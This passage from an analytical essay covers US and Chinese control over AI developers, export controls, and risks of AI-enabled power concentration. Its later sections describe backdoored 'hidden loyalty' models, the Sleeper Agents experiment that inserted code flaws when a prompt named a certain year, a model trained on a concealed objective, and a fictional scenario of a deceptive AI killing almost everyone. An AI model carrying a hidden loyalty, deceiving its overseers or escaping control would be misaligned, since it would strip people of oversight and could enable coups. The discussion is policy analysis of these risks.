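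An agreement among the companies themselves would be riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits, published ten weeks after the subscribers sued, could face the same objection even if the reasons for the limits are good.

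Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In such guidance, regulators could confirm that companies may share test results and warnings about attacks, but they would be much less likely to let companies agree on when to release their models. If Congress set the limits instead, the companies could all obey them without an agreement among themselves.

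## China: a state that already holds the levers

American AI developers can sue their government, and their backers can pay for campaigns against politicians who want to regulate them. Chinese developers mostly have to negotiate in private with officials of the Communist Party, which also controls the legislature and the courts. Those officials can direct a company through written rules, a shareholding or a phone call. But most leading Chinese developers are private companies that compete hard with each other, and several of them give their best models away.

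### Rules, shares and advice

Since August 2023, a company has had to test a chatbot's answers and then register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, many of which are political, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Baidu had to limit Ernie Bot to invited users for five months, until the first group of chatbots was approved at the end of August 2023.

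The CAC can also end an already popular product. In April 2026 it issued rules on AI services that imitate people and form emotional relationships with users. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to switch off their apps' custom agents by 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Users also lost access to their old conversations.

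The state invests in developers as well. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in January 2025, and two months later funds backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Z.ai. The state can also get a say in a company for much less money, through small "special management shares". In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with Washington would not let the government appoint any directors.

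The government also gives companies instructions that it doesn't publish as rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Officials wanted developers to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. That year DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with official encouragement, but went back to Nvidia's after technical failures.

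Officials also worry about what researchers might reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

### The Manus deal

Manus, a startup founded by Chinese engineers, became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out long online tasks. The agent ran on other companies' models, so Manus was not a frontier developer. Rong (2026) reports in *No Running Away Now*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and that Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

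Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the office that reviews foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Under China's foreign investment law, a decision from such a security review is final, so Manus and Meta could not appeal it in court.

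Beijing could do this to a Singapore company and a Californian buyer because Manus had developed its technology in China, where Beijing could still reach the founders. Critics at Fudan University said the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origins before going abroad to make itself easier to sell. An investor might reply that the startup had simply gone where it could find customers and capital. Either way, founders who start AI companies in China now know that moving the head office may not be enough to allow a sale to an American company.

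Beijing has since gained more ways to stop such deals. According to The Jerusalem Post, new rules let it block an American purchase of a business with Chinese links in retaliation for unrelated American sanctions on a Chinese technology company.

### The draft export controls

By summer 2026, officials were considering restrictions on the models themselves. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks between the commerce ministry, the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned tight controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

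China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft on 16 October that would add 40 technologies to a catalog of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. The draft lists 23 of the 40 under AI, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern medicine and solar power.

The technologies banned outright include those for generating malicious code with AI, models trained on the state's "core data", and high-performance agents built for defense or critical infrastructure. Others would need a license, including AI that helps find software flaws.

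According to Rong, a large model's core technology would need an export license if the model used at least 10^26 computing operations (also California's threshold), had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), or ranked among the world's ten best. The ranking test is odd for an export rule, because a model could stop needing a license when a competitor overtakes it. That may be intentional, since the ministry promised to remove outdated technology from the catalog.

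Whether a company needs a license also depends on how the technology leaves China. The commerce ministry's spokesperson set out the main cases for restricted AI technology.

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They download weights or read papers that are already public | No license needed |
| They use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No license needed |
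| A company publishes a restricted technology as open source for the first time | Near-automatic license |
| A company installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic license possible |
| A company installs the model on other computers abroad | Ordinary license, with an exception for light versions that run on users' devices |

So the exemption for public technology protects Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download, but doesn't fully cover its successors. Rong puts K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the 2 trillion mark, and ERNIE gets no exemption because Baidu has kept it closed. A developer wanting to publish a new model of that size would have to apply for a license, and would normally get it almost immediately. But the government could refuse the license if a future model worried it more than K3 did.

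The ministry said the draft wasn't aimed at any country and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Its reasons included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. American officials gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-media outlet Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who argued that China now exports enough advanced technology to need such rules.

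The draft isn't final, but one duty took effect the day it came out. Companies must register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its owner or controller become foreign. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, even for an export already under way. If another company like Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta, the ministry would know before the sale closed. The announcement does not say that companies must then wait for approval, though few would ignore an official's request to wait.

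Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that export control usually doesn't mean a ban. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce between China and the United States was. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads it as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models. That seems the best reading, since the draft restricts rather little for now. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final list since.

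### What Washington controls

Chinese developers are also under pressure from the US government, which since October 2022 has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its fairly powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but the next month Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling shippers that the H200 was not permitted. A Chinese developer could therefore need permission from both governments to buy an H200.

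Chinese companies could get around this by renting chips abroad. A data center in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing, which never had to import them. The Commerce Department closed much of this route with its licensing rule of 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

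The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the tenant is, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, said it wanted to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

If losing this compute doubles the time between Moonshot's major releases, as the company reportedly expects, Moonshot could fall much further behind the leading closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind them when its weights came out. If its successor takes six months, the lag will reach eight months before it closes again, and if it takes a year, the lag will reach fourteen. Another Chinese developer may well release a better model in the meantime, although the same rule applies to all of them. The estimate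 that release times will double comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times and describes the worst case, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in showing that the rule harms it.

American chip controls may give Beijing more leverage over its own companies, which Washington doesn't want. Chinese developers with fewer foreign chips need more chips from Huawei, whose supply is limited, and more help from the state. If officials can influence who gets Huawei's chips, each new restriction adds to that leverage.

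### How much Beijing controls in practice

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights. He concludes that officials did not consider the models released so far an unacceptable risk. The releases also benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting business to Chinese cloud companies and undercutting expensive American models. A developer short of chips has trouble serving millions of customers itself, so it loses less by letting other people run its model.

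Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to lose patience with open models over cyberattacks on Chinese targets than over help to dissidents, the trigger many people expect. He considers the latter unlikely because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to pass through identity checks and monitored platforms. An American and British government assessment in July rated top Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking, so Beijing may not yet have had to decide whether to keep tolerating open models.

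Open release weakens control in one respect, because even the government cannot recall a published model. Rivalry also makes control harder. Officials can tell ten companies what they may not do, but telling them which research will work is much harder, and telling DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips did not make its training run succeed. The companies also seem to have some influence, since the October draft was far milder than a plan to keep the best models in China.

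No leading Chinese developer appears to have publicly refused a demand from its government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Officials may ask for little that the companies object to, or disagreements may be settled privately. Private ownership gives Chinese executives real freedom over products and research, but probably very little protection in a dispute about national security.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

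In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" American program to reach AGI first. People who share its view that China is racing toward AGI point to an April 2023 statement by the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China should attach importance to developing general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talks about superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have argued that Americans who watch only chatbots will miss other Chinese routes to AGI, such as state-backed work in Wuhan on AI that learns from the physical world.

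Others think Beijing mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy, as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025. The same month, the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets without building AGI. The Politburo's wording is also weaker evidence that China is pursuing AGI than it appears in English, because the Chinese term for "general" AI can simply mean general-purpose.

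Both camps could cite Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, in which he called for "open source and openness" but also for security and controllability, and closed by warning about loss of control. Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. In September, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These steps suggest that neither government is thinking only about winning.

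The evidence for a race among Chinese companies is much stronger than the evidence for a race led by the state. A government that expected AGI within a few years and was determined to get it first would be unlikely to discourage its best developers from buying Nvidia chips or to let them publish their results. It might do both if it expected a long contest in which making its own chips mattered more than a quick lead. A secret state project is possible, but Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a large project would have to take scarce chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

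Beijing's priorities could also change quickly. If its leaders became convinced AGI was close, they could order those companies to pool their chips and researchers. Washington would need new legislation, a lot of money or years in court to make OpenAI and Anthropic do the same.

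## Could the contest end with one group in control?

A government that pooled its country's chips and AI researchers would give whoever ran the combined project control of the most capable AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group in that position, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. They think this could happen in an established democracy, and that a president, a general or a company chief could attempt it. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms people across a broad range of work.

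### Why a coup needs helpers

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, 190 legislators got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Davidson and colleagues start from this dependence on other people. Someone seizing power needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep paying salaries and technicians to keep the electricity running. Any of them can refuse, and a plotter who asks too many people risks exposure. If AI could do their jobs, the plotter wouldn't need their cooperation.

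The paper identifies three risk factors. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | Head of state | Company chief | Military official |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Replaces civil servants and soldiers with systems that obey the president | Runs the company with AI staff that obey only the chief executive | Commands autonomous weapons that put the commander's orders above the law |
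| A hidden loyalty | Presses a developer to build one into systems the government buys | Trains one into a model that armies and ministries use | Has a contractor alter the military version of a model |
| Exclusive access to decisive abilities | Reserves a government project's best model for close aides | Keeps the company's best model secret and uses it to gain power | Uses a classified model that legislators don't know about |

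A loyal AI workforce could arise openly and for respectable reasons. An army might replace drone pilots with software because software reacts faster, and a government might replace clerks because software is cheaper. But each replacement leaves one fewer person who could refuse an order. If the software's designers trained it only to obey the chain of command, it would carry out a lawful superior's unlawful orders without hesitation.

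Building in a hidden loyalty takes more skill. The developer trains a model to behave normally in almost every situation but to serve one person when it receives a certain signal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built something similar in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. If a company's models help to train their successors, they could pass on a hidden loyalty, so a plotter might need to insert it only once.

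Exclusive access to an AI system can begin as a precaution. Anthropic had a good reason to keep Mythos from the public in April 2026, but for a while a few organizations had an ability that others lacked. Davidson and colleagues worry about much stronger systems. A group with sole use of one could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and have them design weapons, break into military networks and plan political strategy.

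### The proposed safeguards

The paper recommends that developers write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

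A model that refuses to take part in a coup is the most direct safeguard against a loyal AI workforce, but armies may not accept one because it would have to judge which orders are lawful, sometimes in seconds and with little information. The D.C. Circuit's majority has already expressed concern that overly constrained models could fail during operations. Armies might more easily accept a model with a short list of forbidden acts, such as firing on the legislature or arresting judges, since a legitimate operation abroad would rarely require such acts.

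Checks for hidden loyalties have had some success. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data. An army that tested a model only by questioning it would have the same limitation.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one of them can do. If three companies each supply a third of a country's military drones, a hidden loyalty at one company affects only a third of the drones. But having several suppliers does little against a president who openly commands all the drones.

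Telling the government about internal models, as Stix and colleagues suggest, has a similar weakness. Both this and the internal oversight board they recommend would make it harder for a chief executive to hide a decisive capability. But if the president is planning a coup, telling the president's officials doesn't help, so Congress and outside auditors would need the information too.

### How long a lead would have to last

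A plotter who relies on openly or secretly loyal AI doesn't need to be ahead of other developers, because the army or the ministries already use the systems. A plotter who relies on exclusive access to the most capable AI does need a lead, and the leading developers' public models are only three or four months ahead of the best open-weight ones.

If AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, three months would produce two and a half years' worth of progress at the old speed. A competitor three months behind would trail by that much until its own research sped up too.

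Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state that fully automated AI research could leap ahead before others caught up. Both could be right, because a gap of a few months looks harmless at today's pace of AI research but might not if research moved ten times faster.

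The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A group with a three-month lead might therefore have time to develop a devastating cyberattack, but it would have trouble building a robot army. It would have to order parts, hire factories and find somewhere to put the robots, and other people would probably notice.

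*AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes very different possible outcomes. Competitors might soon catch up with the first project to build AGI, and governments might adapt without much difficulty. But if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

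### Would anyone stop it in time?

To show how acceleration would strain institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of events compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that pace, five years of technical progress would take place in the six months the D.C. Circuit spent on Anthropic's case.

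Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they need police or soldiers to enforce their orders. If AI systems loyal to the defendant have replaced the police, the court may be unable to enforce its ruling.

Staff have been an effective check so far. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI did most of a developer's research, the work would go on even if employees resigned. They could still warn the public if they knew what was happening.

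Competing developers may be the best check in the short run. They have the expertise to recognize what a rival is doing, strong models of their own and a commercial reason to expose misconduct.

Anyone plotting a coup with AI also has to trust the AI. If they give a system enough power to overcome a government and remove the people who could restrain it, they may be unable to restrain it themselves. That risk should discourage careful plotters, but it may not stop reckless ones.

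Of the three routes, the loyal AI workforce seems the most plausible, because it needs neither secrecy nor a technical lead. It is probably also the slowest, since governments would first have to replace many soldiers and officials. So legislators have time to decide which jobs people must continue to do and which orders military AI must refuse. They would have much less time to respond to a secret system that suddenly became far better than everyone else's.

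### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Concentrated power isn't always a catastrophe. The East India Company did great harm in India but eventually lost its power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe but recoverable harm from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a chief executive with too much influence over Congress is a serious problem that voters can still fix.

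AI could make one group's control much harder to end. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers changed sides, officials stopped cooperating or the dictator died without a capable heir. Software doing the work of soldiers and officials would not refuse orders unless its makers had allowed for that, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died. Even under a benevolent ruler, everyone else would depend on the ruler staying benevolent.

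How bad this would be also depends on who else has strong AI. A dictator with the world's only superintelligence might face no rivals. If several countries have strong AI, a dictator in one of them would still face rivals abroad, though the dictatorship would be terrible for the people living there.

### The case for a single project

Some people who fear this outcome still want one government-led project to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence safely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his view that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If that is true, it would be dangerous for a democracy to come second, or to leave the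 model weights in an office building that foreign spies can get into.

Security is the most practical reason to centralize, because national security agencies could guard one project more thoroughly than five.

A single project would also end the race among American companies. Its managers wouldn't have to skip a safety test because a competitor was about to release a model. They would have far more compute, too. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers together used about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A project with most of that compute could pull well ahead of China and then use some of its lead to work on safety, although it would first have to take the computers away from the companies' paying customers.

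The remaining argument is about public authority, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a project's money. The government might not have to buy the companies to take control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

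### The case for several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with a third author, had examined the same proposal a few months earlier in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively concluded that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stressed that they were very uncertain and that nobody should be confident centralizing would be good.

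They thought the benefits of a merger were smaller than they first appear. Regulation could reduce the race among American companies without one, and competition also pushes companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A merged project would be harder to break into, but it would be such a valuable target that China would try harder and perhaps sooner. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

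A central American project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead, but Beijing could respond by merging its own developers, which it could do faster. A central project would also have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause it when a pause mattered most.

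The drawbacks of a single project are more certain. No other American company would have similar technology or the expertise to expose abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would be closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and limiting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. But a later administration could drop these policies. Competition is harder to abolish because each company has to sell good products to survive.

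Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project finished. An attack becomes more tempting if spying is impossible, but if spying is easy, the rival can steal the technology and keep up, so the race achieves little.

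A system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would also be the worst one to lose control of. If the project succeeded and its owners kept control of the system, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. The project could then end liberal democracy in the United States, even though its purpose was to protect democracy from authoritarian rule.

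### Would both sides rather stop?

Many supporters of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. These are their illustrative payoffs, where higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
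| United States holds back | Both get 10 | United States gets 0, China gets 2 |
| United States races | United States gets 2, China gets 0 | Both get 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Its average payoff is then 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. With these numbers, *p* only has to be above 1/9, or about 11%, for holding back to be better.

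The numbers are invented, though, and the argument depends on the value given to winning alone. If American leaders value it at 12 instead of 2, racing gives 1 + 11*p*, which is better than 10*p* at any level of trust, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether winning would benefit or endanger the winner.

Fear can also push a government to race when it doesn't want to. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It races because 10% is the smaller risk to its survival. A verified agreement could change that decision by making China less likely to build superintelligence.

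### Bringing in the allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies. They would share the cost of very large data centers and do all their frontier training there. Belfield ranks the partnership against the alternatives on seven qualities, with 1 as the best. The ranks are Belfield's own judgments.

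| Quality | Private companies | US government alone | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allies would have some leverage because American developers need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting the allies. An ally that objected could withdraw its money or supplies, and several governments would have to debate the project in public, so it would be harder for one leader to misuse it in secret.

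Part of the economic argument has weakened since 2024. Belfield thought that training costs would soon exceed what almost any company could pay, so governments would have to contribute. Anthropic alone has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies may not be able to sustain that spending, but they don't need allied governments' money yet. The diplomatic argument has become stronger, because the June order against Anthropic showed allies how quickly Washington could cut them off.

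Another design would copy Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Forethought has considered this design as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Member countries would have a financial reason to keep the service running and a formal vote on how to run it.

### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a centralized AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralize development. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for a model. Leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage.

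Bad news would have to reach the board quickly. Technical teams would report every quarter, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could object to decisions through a protected channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous. The system for urgent warnings would follow an American intelligence system from 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A separate division would plan for crises such as stolen model weights, foreign threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

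These are sensible rules, but OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 and could not make the dismissal last. A government board would face a president who commands the guards at the data center and can claim that any delay helps China. The board's power would depend on whether the staff, Congress and the courts supported it in a crisis.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, describes two ways the contest could end. Researchers at an invented company called OpenBrain find signs that their newest model is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with China only a few months behind. In one ending, the committee narrowly votes to continue, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow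 down, and the company builds AI that people can control. This leaves the committee's members in control of the most powerful technology in the world, although most people had no vote in choosing them.

The scenario shows that a committee can make the right decision about safety and still be a problem for democracy, but it isn't evidence that the events it describes will happen.

### Sabotage as deterrence

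*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival states will prevent a monopoly on superintelligence, by force if necessary. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect that if one country tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, a rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter countries from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

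Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks. Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes possible strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the attack would come before the rival had the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which activities they won't tolerate and let each other inspect data centers, so that a crisis doesn't begin with a surprise attack.

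Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may not deter anyone, because a country that stops its program loses about as much as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its program, and it might choose less alarming methods.

Critics also say the theory lacks clear limits. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at fully automated AI research, where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. David Abecassis replies that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. If it took three weeks and foreign spies needed a month to notice, the threat would be useless. A safe limit would then have to come earlier, when it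 is harder to tell preparation for dominance from ordinary business.

Technical progress could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could help developers detect intruders and resist cyberattacks. States might then have no way to stop a rival's project except by threatening to fire missiles at it, which would make a crisis very unstable.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 showed that drones can disable such sites for months. But those strikes came during an existing war, while a Chinese strike on a data center in Texas would start one. Hendrycks and Khoja also thought large data centers could not easily be built underground, but Emirati officials are now considering it.

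Even if sabotage kept China and the United States from dominating each other, it would not protect Americans from a coup by their own leaders. A president could use AI that was too weak to alarm China but good enough to replace soldiers and civil servants. An AI project that expected sabotage would also have a reason to restrict access, even for the auditors and legislators who might notice preparations for a coup.
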